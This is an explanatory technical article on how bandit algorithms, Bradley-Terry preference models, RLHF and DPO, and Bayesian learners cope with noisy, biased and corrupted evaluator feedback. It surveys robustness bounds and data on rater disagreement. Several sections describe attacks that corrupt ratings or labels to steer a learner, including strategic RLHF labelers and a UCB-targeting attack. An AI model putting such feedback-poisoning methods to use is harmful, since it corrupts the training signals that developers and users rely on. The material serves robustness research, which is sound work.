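# How bandit algorithms, preference models and Bayesian learners update on noisy and biased evaluator feedback

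## What does a learner receive from an evaluator, and how does noise differ from bias?

Many machine-learning systems learn what to do from judgements of their output. A news site counts which headlines readers click, and a chatbot company pays people to say which of two answers they prefer. The evaluator is the person, group or model that supplies these judgements, and the learner is the system that receives them. The learner needs an update rule, which turns each new piece of feedback into a change in its estimates, beliefs or policy (its way of choosing what to do). Evaluators make mistakes, differ in taste and sometimes lie, and such feedback does much more harm under some update rules than others.

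A bandit algorithm repeatedly chooses from a set of options and receives feedback only on the option it chose. A preference model turns comparisons into scores. A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to each hypothesis and revises those probabilities after every judgement.

### Scores, approvals and comparisons

An evaluator can score a single item on a scale or simply approve or disapprove of it. A comparison instead records which of two items the evaluator prefers. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a judgement of one item in isolation has no built-in reference point, so the evaluator alone must keep the scale consistent. Comparisons are easier to give and less prone to inconsistency, but each provides at most one bit of information, and a model that learns from them can attribute an answer's success to the wrong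 feature.

### From a rating to an update

The simplest update rule is the running average. After the nth rating,

new estimate = old estimate + (rating − old estimate) / n.

Noise is error that averages out, or only weakens the signal, as ratings accumulate, while bias is systematic error that remains however many ratings the learner collects. Suppose a learner estimates a value by averaging its ratings. If four ratings average 6 and the fifth is 9, the estimate moves to 6.6. Now suppose every rating equals the true value plus a fixed shift of 0.5 and an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2. The random part of the average has a standard deviation of 0.2 after 100 ratings and 0.02 after 10,000, but the shift is still 0.5.

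*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) applies this distinction to evaluators who work under strain. If the effects of strain are independent and centred on zero, they average out in a large dataset. A persistent shift remains, even when every evaluator works alone. Correlation between evaluators is a separate problem, because it lowers the number of effectively independent labels. The paper offers a hypothesis and a plan for testing it but no measurements yet, though the statistical point does not depend on the result.

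Researchers usually measure a bandit algorithm's performance by its regret, which is how much worse the learner did over T rounds than the best fixed choice would have done. If the best headline would have drawn 70 clicks in 100 rounds and the learner's choices drew 62, the regret is 8. When feedback is biased, regret measured in ratings can be near zero while regret measured in true quality keeps growing.

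For comparisons the standard tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each item a score r and sets

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The log-odds that A wins equal the difference in scores, so a difference of 0.405 gives A a 0.60 probability of winning. The model therefore has some unreliability built in, with outcomes close to a coin toss when the scores are nearly equal and almost certain when they are far apart. Adding the same amount to both scores does not change the probability, so no number of comparisons will reveal their absolute level. Statisticians would say that only the difference is identifiable, meaning that unlimited data of this kind would determine it.

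A Bayesian learner uses Bayes' rule, which is simplest in odds form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

Suppose an evaluator's accuracy q, the probability that a judgement matches the correct one, is 0.8. If a learner starts with even odds that A is correct, one vote for A multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2, giving 4 to 1, and a second independent vote for A raises them to 16 to 1. These odds are reliable only if the assumed accuracy and independence hold. If the learner's model of how feedback arises does not include the true process, the model is misspecified, but the learner still multiplies the odds in the same way.

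### How comparisons train a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts the Bradley-Terry model to work on chatbots. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it as now one component of post-training, the tuning that follows a model's initial training on text; another is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the usual pipeline in three phases. Developers first fine-tune the model on good example answers, which gives a starting policy π_ref. This policy then produces pairs of answers, evaluators pick a winner from each pair, and developers fit a reward model, a network that gives every answer a score, by minimising the average of

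−log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)).

In the last phase reinforcement learning adjusts the policy π to maximise

average score − τ × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The KL term measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting policy. It keeps the policy close to the kind of answer the reward model scores accurately. The policy that maximises this objective multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/τ) and rescales. If A and B start out equally likely and A scores 0.405 higher, the optimal policy produces A 1.5 times as often as B at τ = 1, and about 58 times as often at τ = 0.1. A smaller τ means harder optimisation, which magnifies the effect of all score differences, including those caused by errors.

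Direct preference optimisation (DPO) runs the same relation backwards. Any policy implies a score for each answer, namely τ log(π/π_ref) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The constant cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, so developers can skip the separate reward model and train the policy itself by minimising

−log σ(τ log[π(winner)/π_ref(winner)] − τ log[π(loser)/π_ref(loser)]).

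Rafailov and colleagues show that a comparison's weight in the policy update is the probability that the current policy implies for the opposite verdict. This speeds up learning when the labels are right, but it gives a large weight to mistaken labels on clear cases, because the policy rates them as improbable. If the policy gives the correct verdict a probability of 0.9, a correct label gets a weight of 0.1 and a mistaken label gets 0.9, nine times as much. Several proposed loss corrections for wrong labels work by changing this weight.

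### Four kinds of error

Random flips are the mildest kind. The flip rate ε is the probability that a recorded comparison is the reverse of the correct one. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, picture annotation in two stages: the evaluator's intended verdict follows the Bradley-Terry model, and then a distraction, or someone tampering with the data, reverses some of the verdicts. If p is the probability that A wins before any flips, the recorded probability is

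(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p).

They also argue that the flip rate ε varies from item to item, since long or difficult answers are harder to judge attentively. As long as ε stays below one half, flips don't change which answer in a pair is preferred more often. But uneven flip rates distort the score gaps that a model fits across many pairs.

A biased evaluator consistently favors some feature other than quality. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the examples of longer answers, which look more helpful, and fluent wrong answers, which sound confident. Evaluators are also known to favor answers in a particular position and answers that agree with the user. In the Bradley-Terry model, a bias adds a fixed amount to the log-odds whenever the feature is present.

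Evaluators can disagree without anyone being mistaken. One person may want detail and another brevity, and a single pooled score may describe neither preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) add in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people may also interpret the instructions differently. For example, one person may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each person's interpretation can be stable, so asking the same person twice will not reveal the difference.

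The last kind is deliberate misreporting. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study labelers who misstate their preferences to steer the final policy towards their own ends. For one published method of pooling diverse preferences, they prove that a single such labeler can make the resulting policy almost arbitrarily bad. In their proof, the labeler overstates a preference about a feature that matters to nobody, including the labeler. This is a worst case, so we learn little from it about typical labelers. Much of the theory ignores motives and measures only the corruption C, which is either the total amount by which someone has altered the feedback over all rounds or the number of altered comparisons.

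### A worked example

Suppose that evaluators who apply the intended standard prefer answer A to answer B with probability 0.60, which is a log-odds of 0.405. Flipping each preference with probability ε = 0.2 lowers this to 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.56. Flips multiply the distance from one half by 1 − 2ε, here reducing it from 0.10 to 0.06, so A stays ahead for any ε below 0.5. At ε = 0.2, however, the learner needs nearly three times as many comparisons to establish A's lead with the same confidence. A learner that ignores the flips will also estimate the score gap as 0.24 instead of 0.405, and more data will not correct that error, although the ranking will still be right.

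If no votes are flipped but B is the longer answer and evaluators favour length by 0.8 log-odds, the log-odds for A become 0.405 − 0.8 = −0.395, a probability of about 0.40, and the order reverses. A Bayesian learner comparing the hypotheses "A wins 60% of the time" and "B wins 60% of the time" multiplies the odds on the first by 1.5 for each vote for A and divides them by 1.5 for each vote for B. After 100 comparisons with the typical 40 votes for A, the odds are about 3,300 to 1 in favour of the wrong hypothesis. After 200 comparisons, they are about 11 million to 1.

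### How often evaluators disagree or err

Expert evaluators often disagree. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals compared unlabelled pieces of work from their own occupation, and each comparison took over an hour on average. Two experts agreed 70.8% of the time, counting it as half an agreement when one called a tie and the other picked a winner. An automated grader built on GPT-5 agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) gives a similar figure for research reports. Three experts from a pool of 16 labelled each of 5,651 pairs, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time.

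If every pair has one correct answer and each expert finds it independently with accuracy q, two experts agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². Agreement of 71.4% then implies q of about 0.83, or a flip rate of 0.17. The assumption of one correct answer is shaky, since agreement in the same dataset was clearly higher on law than on the arts, where taste counts for more. The assumption of independence is a more serious problem, because evaluators can share a bias. In the worked example, two evaluators who apply the intended standard agree 52% of the time, as do two with the slant towards length, while two with flips agree 51% of the time. The slanted pair, who rank the answers wrongly, would therefore score slightly higher on an agreement check than the noisy pair, who rank them correctly.

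People also disagree with themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues searched two public datasets for cases in which one annotator had rated near-identical material more than once. In PRISM, a collection of rated chatbot conversations, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 19.9% of such cases. One annotator gave the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where annotators rate how harmful a prompt is, the raw figure is 35.7%, but some of the prompts compared differ in meaning. Among prompts that the researchers judged equivalent, about 29% of the paired ratings differed by more than 15 points.

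The less consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average, so their inconsistency was not pure noise. Including them makes the overall average more lenient. The more consistent annotators aren't necessarily closer to the truth, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, compared AI judges with people on three software-engineering benchmarks: 1,163 code summaries with three raters each, 400 commit messages (short notes explaining a code change) with six, and 124 code snippets with nine. On every criterion, human raters fell short of high consensus on more than a third of the items. The usual test scores an AI judge against the median human rating, which is smoother than any one person's ratings. The study therefore also scored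 each human against the median of the others. Against this fairer baseline, the best judges from the original studies did worse than the humans overall, and three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, showed no consistent improvement.

AI judges also let experimenters, who can repeat the same question many times, measure noise and bias separately. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models to compare 29 pairs of closely matched answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's own majority verdict on the same pair. The order of the answers varied between trials, so some of this apparent noise may be bias toward answers in a particular position.

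In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges at the least random setting. Agreement with human experts on MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons of chatbot answers, ranged from 79% to 85% with ties excluded. Every judge showed almost no preference for longer answers under the one set of instructions tested. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B both scored above 0.95 for self-agreement across repeated runs, yet both strongly favoured answers in one position. Qwen's preference was 19 percentage points away from an even split, which on evenly matched answers is a bias of about 0.8 log-odds, the same size as in the worked example.

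Showing evaluators A and B in both orders largely corrects a position slant. A slant of 0.8 towards the first slot then helps each answer half the time, and A's average probability of winning is 0.59, close to the true 0.60. Swapping the order doesn't correct a length slant, because an answer's length is the same in either slot.

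## How do bandit algorithms respond to noisy and corrupted ratings?

Bandit algorithms are named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", whose payout rates the player does not know. In each of T rounds, the learner chooses one of K options, called arms, and receives a rating between 0 and 1. An arm's gap Δ is how far its true mean rating falls below the best arm's. Regret is the total of the chosen arms' gaps over all rounds, so each round spent on an arm with a gap of 0.1 adds 0.1 to it. A news site testing ten headlines has to show the weaker ones often enough to find out that they are weaker, and it loses clicks by showing them.

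### Four update rules

The upper confidence bound rule (UCB) keeps a running average of each arm's ratings and adds a bonus for uncertainty. In the version analysed by Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, the learner chooses in round t the arm with the largest

average rating + 3s √(log t / n),

where n is the number of ratings the arm has received so far and s measures the spread of the ratings. Suppose s is 0.5 and 1,000 rounds have passed. An arm that averages 0.3 over 25 ratings then gets a total of about 1.09, while an arm that averages 0.7 over 975 ratings gets about 0.83, so the learner tries the first arm again. A wrong rating keeps a weight of 1/n in the average, and new ratings dilute it. But this dilution happens only while the learner keeps choosing the arm, and a low early rating makes it do so less often.

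Active arm elimination tries the remaining arms in rotation. After n ratings of each, it treats every average as accurate to within about √(log T / n), and it drops an arm whose average falls below another's by more than the two margins combined. With honest ratings, an arm with gap Δ is dropped after roughly log T / Δ² tries and adds about log T / Δ to the regret. If an error eliminates an arm, the learner can't correct it, because it collects no further ratings of that arm.

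A constant step size replaces the shrinking 1/n of the running average with a fixed fraction, for example

new estimate = old estimate + 0.1 × (rating − old estimate).

With a constant step size of 0.1, each new rating reduces the weight of all earlier ones by a tenth, so the estimate never converges. Even after a million ratings, its variance is still 1/19 of a single rating's variance, the same as for an average of 19 ratings. However, early errors fade faster than in a running average. If the first of 45 ratings was too high by 1, the running average is still off by 0.022, whereas the constant-step estimate is off by 0.001. A bias of 0.1 in every rating shifts both estimates by 0.1.

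EXP3 stores a probability for each arm instead of an average. When it chooses an arm that had probability p and receives rating x, it adds x/p to that arm's running total and nothing to the others. It then makes each arm's probability proportional to e raised to a small multiple of its total. Dividing by p compensates for how seldom the learner tries an arm, so on average each total grows as if the learner had seen every arm's rating. The division also magnifies errors. If a rating is wrong by 0.5 on an arm with a probability of 5%, the total is wrong by 10. The error stays in the total, but no arm's probability falls to zero, so later ratings can still outweigh it.

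EXP3 doesn't assume that an arm's mean stays fixed. Its regret is at most about √(KT), leaving out logarithmic factors, for any sequence of ratings. But when the ratings are uncorrupted, it learns more slowly than algorithms that assume fixed means. With two arms, a gap Δ of 0.1 and a million rounds, √(KT) is about 1,400, while log T / Δ is about 140.

Random flips mostly slow learning. As with comparisons, they shrink the gaps between the arms' average ratings without reversing their order, so the learner needs more ratings to distinguish the arms.

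### How a few early ratings can mislead the learner

Elimination is fast because it stops collecting ratings once the evidence looks strong enough, but this also makes it easy to mislead. Suppose headline A has a true mean of 0.6, headline B has 0.5, and the learner plans for 10,000 rounds. An attacker changes every early rating of A to 0. The averages then differ by about 0.5, and the combined margin, 2√(log T / n), falls below 0.5 after 148 ratings of each headline. The learner drops A and shows B for the remaining 9,700 rounds, for a total regret of nearly 1,000. With a million rounds, the attacker needs only 222 false ratings, and the regret is about 100,000.

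UCB never drops an arm, but it returns to one that looks poor only about log T times in T rounds, so an attacker can corrupt every rating of that arm with little total corruption. In the attack designed by Jun and colleagues, the attacker intercepts ratings between the evaluator and the learner to make the learner favour a target arm. Whenever the learner tries another arm, the attacker lowers the rating just enough to keep that arm's average a set margin below the target's. The attacker doesn't need to know the true means. With a margin equal to s, the learner tries each of the other arms at most about 126 times in a million rounds, and the total corruption grows only with log T. Raising the target's ratings instead would take far more corruption, since the attacker would have to do it in nearly every round.

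### Layers that learn at different speeds

Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, looked for an algorithm that learns nearly as fast as UCB on uncorrupted ratings and gets worse only gradually as someone falsifies more of them. One example is click fraud, in which bots trigger a competitor's advertisement and never click on it. In each round of their model, the learner sets its probability of choosing each arm, and every arm draws an uncorrupted rating. An adversary who sees both the probabilities and the ratings can then alter the ratings, but only before the learner draws its arm. The corruption in a round is the largest change made to any arm's rating, and C is the sum over all rounds.

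A learner that knows the total corruption C can simply widen its margins by C/n, the most that corruption can move an average of n ratings. It then keeps the best arm with high probability, but the wider margins slow its learning even when every rating is honest. With C = 100, the extra margin stays above 0.1 until an arm has received 1,000 ratings.

When C is unknown, the algorithm runs about log T copies of the elimination rule, called layers. In each round it picks layer ℓ with probability 2^(−ℓ), and that layer chooses the arm and records the rating. The seventh layer acts in one round out of 128, so if C = 100, the corruption in its ratings totals only about 0.8 on average, which slightly wider margins can absorb. This subsampling works because the adversary has to alter the ratings before knowing which layer will act.

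The seventh layer is reliable but slow, since it needs about 128 rounds to collect one rating. The first layer acts in at least half of the rounds, so it settles on an arm quickly, but a few false ratings can make it settle on the wrong one. The algorithm corrects this through global elimination, which means that when a layer drops an arm, all faster layers drop it too. If a fast layer has no arms left, the learner plays one from the next fastest layer that still has any.

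With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is at most of the order of

Σ [KC log(KT/δ) + log T] / Δ × log(KT/δ),

where the sum runs over all arms except the best. With no corruption, this is worse than UCB's bound by one factor of log T. The C/Δ part comes from the wait for a reliable layer. That layer needs around 1/Δ² ratings of a poor arm, up to logarithms, and it acts about once in C rounds. The poor arm can therefore survive for C/Δ² rounds, at a cost of Δ each.

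Some regret proportional to C is unavoidable. Lykouris and colleagues prove this for any rule whose regret on uncorrupted two-arm problems grows only with log T. Such a rule rarely tries the arm that looks worse for long stretches. An adversary who falsifies the ratings before such a stretch can make the best arm look worse, and the learner then takes a long time to correct its estimate. If regret is measured in true ratings, a simpler argument covers every rule. Suppose one arm's true rating is always 1 and the other's is always 0, and the adversary makes them look identical for the first C rounds. The learner can only guess during those rounds, so its expected regret over them is C/2.

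### Reducing the cost of corruption

In the 2018 bound, C multiplies the ordinary regret. Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, replaced the product with a sum, on the order of KC + Σ log²T / Δ. Their algorithm, BARBAR, works in epochs of increasing length and never permanently drops an arm. It estimates each arm's gap from the latest epoch alone, then tries the arm in the next epoch a number of times proportional to 1/gap². An arm with an estimated gap of 0.5 gets 4 tries for every 100 given to an arm with an estimated gap of 0.1. False ratings in one epoch distort the next, but fresh ratings soon replace them.

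In a hard case with K = 10 arms, T = 100,000 rounds and gaps of 0.01, regret is on the order of √(KT), or 1,000, even when the ratings are honest. BARBAR's guarantee stays at that order until the corruption C reaches about 100, whereas the 2018 guarantee worsens with any appreciable corruption.

BARBAR's factor K arises because an adversary who uses the whole corruption budget in one epoch can make all K arms look equally good. The learner then tests all of them at length in the next epoch, which can be up to K times as long. Later algorithms removed this factor. *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Corruption-tolerant Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (Hu and Chen, 2025) does so by fixing the length of each epoch in advance and giving the spare rounds to the arm that looked best in the previous epoch. This reduces the regret due to corruption from KC to C.

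A constant step size can also limit the damage from false ratings. *Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits* (Liu, Wang and Fang, 2025) studies SAMBA, a rule that stores only its current choice probabilities. When an arm other than the current favourite receives a rating x, its probability p rises by α × p × x, where α is the step size. When the favourite receives a rating, the other arms' probabilities shrink. A false rating changes the probabilities only once, when it arrives, and later ratings gradually remove its effect.

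Liu and colleagues prove that SAMBA's regret is on the order of K log T / Δ + C/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap, and call this asymptotically optimal. But with a gap of 0.1, the corruption term C/Δ is ten times C. The step size must also be below Δ / (best mean − Δ), which is 0.2 for the same gap and a best mean of 0.6. Because the gap isn't known in advance, there is no way to be sure that a chosen step size is small enough.

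Another line of work, on "best-of-both-worlds" algorithms, starts from algorithms similar to EXP3 and tries to match UCB on honest ratings too. Zimmert and Seldin's Tsallis-INF (2021) is a leading example. Ito, Tsuchiya and Honda (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Multi-Armed Bandit Algorithm with Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds*, designed one that also benefits when ratings vary little. The main term of its regret on honest ratings is proportional to variance/Δ instead of 1/Δ. Ratings between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most 0.25. If evaluators' ratings of the same arm have a standard deviation of 0.1, the variance is 0.01, and the main term is 25 times smaller than at that maximum. Under corruption, the regret bound is of order R + √(CR), where R is the bound on honest ratings.

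### Corrupted ratings or true ones?

Ito and colleagues measure regret in the ratings after corruption, so the term √(CR) can be much smaller than C without contradicting the lower bound. With R = 100 and C = 1,000, their expression gives about 420, but converting it to regret in the true ratings can add an amount on the order of C.

EXP3's √(KT) guarantee holds at any level of corruption because it bounds regret measured in the corrupted ratings. Gupta and colleagues give an example with two arms whose true ratings are 1 and 0. An adversary swaps the ratings at random in half of the first 2C rounds, so both arms average 0.5 in the corrupted ratings and a learner has almost no regret by that measure whichever it picks. But it picks the worthless arm half the time and loses about C in true ratings. True ratings are the better measure when the falsified ratings are fake reviews or fraudulent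 clicks, because nobody wants the learner to maximise those.

The bounds above assume that the adversary commits before the learner draws its arm, but a human evaluator normally reads an answer before rating it. In *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024) let the adversary see the chosen arm first, and count in C only the changes to ratings that the learner receives. Choosing arms at random then gives no protection, because the adversary can wait until the learner tries the best arm. They prove that such an adversary can make any algorithm lose on the order of KC. When C is unknown, their best additive guarantee is √(KT) + KC², which becomes useless once total corruption reaches about √T, or about 100 over 10,000 rounds.

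The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Paper | Regret counted in | Extra regret due to corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Lykouris and colleagues | corrupted ratings, with an extension to true ones | KC/Δ, summed over the arms |
| Gupta and colleagues | true ratings | KC |
| Ito and colleagues | corrupted ratings | √(CR) |
| Wang and colleagues | true ratings | KC if C is known, KC² if not |
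| Hu and Chen | true ratings | C |
| Liu and colleagues | true ratings | C/Δ |

Recent work extends these bounds to contextual bandits, where the best arm depends on the situation, such as which user is visiting a site. If ratings depend linearly on d features, the optimal regret is of order d√T + dC, according to *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026). *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) covers more general models and gives a bound of order √(TD(C + log|F|)), where C counts corrupted rounds, F is the set of candidate models and D measures how hard exploration is. In this bound, 1,000 corrupted rounds out of 10,000 contribute about 3,200 even if D is only 1. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) allows the true values to change over time and the corruption to depend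 on the chosen action, and still measures regret in true ratings.

### What the guarantees are worth against a biased evaluator

If evaluators add 0.1 to the rating of every long answer for 10,000 rounds, the total corruption C is 1,000. With ten arms, the KC term in BARBAR's regret bound is then 10,000, which is as much as any learner could lose in that many rounds. Even a bound of exactly C would allow a loss of 0.1 in every round.

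An ordinary learner that ignores the slant does about as well. A slant of 0.1 can reverse the order of two arms only if their true means differ by less than 0.1, so after the learning phase the learner loses less than 0.1 per round. Suppose short answer A deserves 0.60 and long answer B deserves 0.55, but raters add 0.1 to long answers. B's ratings then average 0.65, and the learner settles on B. Over 10,000 rounds, its regret measured by the ratings is close to zero, but its true regret is about 500. Gupta and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about an adversary who corrupts each round with a fixed probability η. The corruption shifts each mean by up to η, and the ordinary elimination rule has regret of about ηT over T rounds.

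C can also be large when the corruption is harmless. If evaluators add 0.1 to the rating of every answer, long or short, C is still 1,000, but the differences between arms are unchanged, so the learner loses nothing. The corruption bounds are useful against a burst of false ratings that is small compared with T. For a lasting bias, the size of C matters less than which arms the bias favors and whether the learner knows anything about its pattern.

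*The price of unfairness in linear bandits with biased feedback* (Gaucher, Carpentier and Giraud, 2022) shows that an algorithm can correct for biased evaluations when it knows which group attribute the bias depends on. In the paper's model, true quality depends linearly on known features, and the evaluation is biased according to the group attribute. The algorithm estimates the bias and corrects for it, with a worst-case regret of about T^(2/3) over T rounds, compared with the √T typical without the bias. Over 10,000 rounds, that is about 460 instead of 100, ignoring constants. Regret still grows more slowly than T, which the corruption bounds cannot guarantee when the bias persists.

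Some biases depend on the learner's past choices. *On Mitigating Affinity Bias through Bandits with Evolving Biased Feedback* (Faw, Caramanis and Hoffmann, 2025) models hiring committees that favour candidates who resemble earlier hires. An arm's average rating is its true mean multiplied by a weight that rises with the share of rounds in which the learner has chosen it. A bad arm with an early advantage can then look better each time the learner picks it, and UCB's true regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. In simulations with true means of 0.4 and 0.6, EXP3 often failed in the same way.

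Dividing each rating by its weight would remove this bias but could greatly increase the variance. If the weight equals the arm's share, the division multiplies the ratings of an arm with a 1% share by 100 and their variance by 10,000. An elimination rule avoids this problem without knowing the weights. Because it tries the surviving arms in rotation, their shares stay nearly equal and the weights hardly affect the comparison. Faw and colleagues prove that its true regret grows only with log T, provided that T is large enough and the initial imbalance is modest. However, 148 false ratings defeated this kind of rule in the headline example. A designer who expects self-reinforcing bias therefore has reason to choose a different rule from one who expects an early attack.

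A related problem arises when evaluators see earlier ratings. *Bandit Learning with Biased Human Feedback* (Tang and Ho, 2019) analyses two models of this. In the first, the chance of a positive rating depends on the arm's quality and its average rating so far. If the two have fixed weights, say one half each, the average still settles at the true quality, because each new rater pulls it part of the way back. In the second, raters give more weight to the average as the number of earlier ratings grows. For example, if a rater's own experience counts as much as five earlier ratings, it has a weight of one half after five ratings but only 5% after 95. The first few ratings then have a lasting effect, so the average settles at a random value, and no bandit algorithm can keep regret from growing in proportion to the number of rounds, T.

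### Simulated human ratings in translation

In an early experiment, *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback* (Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber, 2017) tested several kinds of imperfect rating on machine-translation systems. The systems had already been trained on example translations from German and Chinese into English. Each system then translated about 165,000 sentences and received one score per translation, without a correct translation to learn from. The experiment simulated these scores from BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. With undistorted scores, one pass through the sentences raised the average sentence score by 2.8 points out of 100 for German and 1.1 for Chinese.

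The researchers then distorted the scores in three ways. Rounding them to six or more levels did not reduce the gain, and rounding to two levels still left some improvement. To imitate disagreement between raters, they added random noise based on 7,200 sentences that several people had rated. The gain shrank by about 30% at the full human level of variance but did not shrink at a fifth of that level. They imitated harsh and generous raters by raising each score to a power. Most settings kept at least 90% of the gain, but the harshest, a power of four, which turns a score of 0.3 into 0.008, cut the gain for Chinese by 35%.

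Variance did the most harm of the three distortions, but none of them systematically favoured a worse translation. Raising scores to a power leaves their order unchanged, so harsh and generous raters still agree on which translation is best. A preference for long translations could change that order, but the experiment did not include one. Real evaluators have biases of this kind, such as the position bias that Norman and colleagues later measured in AI judges.

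## What changes when the evaluator compares options instead of scoring them?

A harsh evaluator and a generous one can score two translations differently but still agree on which is better. A learner that collects comparisons therefore avoids errors of scale, such as an evaluator's habit of adding 0.1 to every rating. But comparisons don't remove a preference for long answers, because that preference changes which answer the evaluator picks.

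### The dueling bandit

In a dueling bandit, the learner chooses two options in each round and sees only which one the evaluator picks. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (2026) gives two standard definitions of regret for evaluators who follow the Bradley-Terry model. Average regret is the mean of the two options' shortfalls from the best score, and weak regret is the smaller shortfall. If the best headline is compared with one that scores 0.4 lower, the average regret for that round is 0.2 and the weak regret is zero. Weak regret suits a chatbot whose users read two answers and keep the better one, while average regret suits a news site that loses something whenever it shows a poor headline.

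Most guarantees concern average regret, which is how far the two compared options fall short of the best one, on average. The learner can bring this to zero only by comparing the best option with itself, which yields no information, so every informative comparison adds regret.

### Which option counts as the best?

If evaluators don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, there may be no scores to subtract, and the designer has to define the best option in terms of win probabilities. Jamieson, Katariya and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Dueling Bandits*, compare two definitions. The Condorcet winner beats every other option more than half the time. An option's Borda score is its probability of beating an opponent drawn at random from the other options, and the Borda winner has the highest score. The two can differ, as in this example:

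| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wins | – | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| B wins | 0.49 | – | 0.90 | 0.695 |
| C wins | 0.49 | 0.10 | – | 0.295 |

If 51% of a group rank A first, 49% rank it last, and 90% prefer B to C, then A is the Condorcet winner and B is the Borda winner. A is the favourite of a narrow majority, whereas few people rank B last.

The choice of definition also affects how much error the learner can tolerate. A slant of two percentage points against A would make it lose both of its contests, and B would become the Condorcet winner. The learner needs about 9,600 comparisons of A with B to show that A wins, if the 95% margin of error must be no larger than A's lead of 0.01. By the same standard, it needs only about 50 comparisons of each option with random opponents to show that B has a higher Borda score than A. Random flips at a uniform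 rate ε preserve both winners but shrink their leads. At ε = 0.2, B's Borda lead falls from 0.185 to 0.111, and A's win probability against B falls from 0.51 to 0.506.

The Borda winner has its own weakness, because it depends on the other options in the pool. If C is withdrawn, A wins by 0.51 to 0.49, even though C lost to both of the others. Someone who can add weak options to the pool can therefore change the Borda winner without falsifying any verdicts.

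A Borda winner always exists, apart from ties, but a Condorcet winner may not. Suppose a third of evaluators rank the options A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 2/3, even though every evaluator is consistent. Jamieson and colleagues found no Condorcet winner in MSLR-WEB10k, a Microsoft dataset for ranking web pages.

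If evaluators share one standard and differ only by random Bradley-Terry error, there is always a Condorcet winner, and it is also the Borda winner. The group in the table doesn't fit that model. Based on A's record against B and B's record against C, the model predicts that A beats C about 90% of the time. A pool of people with different tastes may fit neither the model nor the weaker assumption that a Condorcet winner exists.

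### Two bandits playing against each other

*Versatile Dueling Bandits* (Saha and Gaillard, 2022) splits the problem between two ordinary bandit algorithms. One picks the first option and the other picks the second. Each receives a rating of 1 if its option wins and 0 if it loses. The paper proves that the expected dueling regret is the average of the two algorithms' regrets.

Even if the evaluator never changes, an option's chance of winning depends on what the other player picks, so its average rating can drift. UCB and elimination are unsuitable because they assume fixed means. Saha and Gaillard use Tsallis-INF, the best-of-both-worlds algorithm, for both players. With K options and T rounds, the regret against any fixed option is at most about 4√(KT), even if the win probabilities change arbitrarily from round to round. If they stay fixed and there is a Condorcet winner, the regret grows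 only as the sum of log T / Δ over the other options, where Δ is the winner's probability of beating that option minus one half.

False verdicts add at most 2C to this second bound when regret is measured by the true preferences. In an earlier bound by Agarwal, Agarwal and Patil (2021), the corruption term is K²C/Δ, or 1,000C when there are K = 10 options and the smallest gap Δ is 0.1. Saha and Gaillard's C counts changes to every comparison that involves the best option, including comparisons the learner doesn't make, so an attack on many options at once increases C quickly.

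Random flips make C grow in proportion to T, which makes the 2C bound too loose to be useful. But such flips only shrink the gaps, so the main term log T / Δ still applies once it is multiplied by 1/(1 − 2ε)², which is about 2.8 at ε = 0.2 and 25 at ε = 0.4. In simulations with ten options, Saha and Gaillard flipped 20% and then 40% of the verdicts. The regret of every algorithm they tested rose considerably, and theirs remained the lowest. A panel that applies one rubric, with occasional careless or fraudulent votes, would come close to meeting their assumptions.

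### Giving less weight to unfamiliar comparisons

A chatbot can produce far more answers than anyone could compare pair by pair, so a learner has to generalise from features such as length or tone. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (Di, He and Gu, 2024) assumes that an option's score is a linear function of d known features and that honest verdicts depend on the difference between two options' scores, as in the Bradley-Terry model. An adversary sees each chosen pair and the honest verdict before deciding whether to flip that verdict, and can flip at most C verdicts in total.

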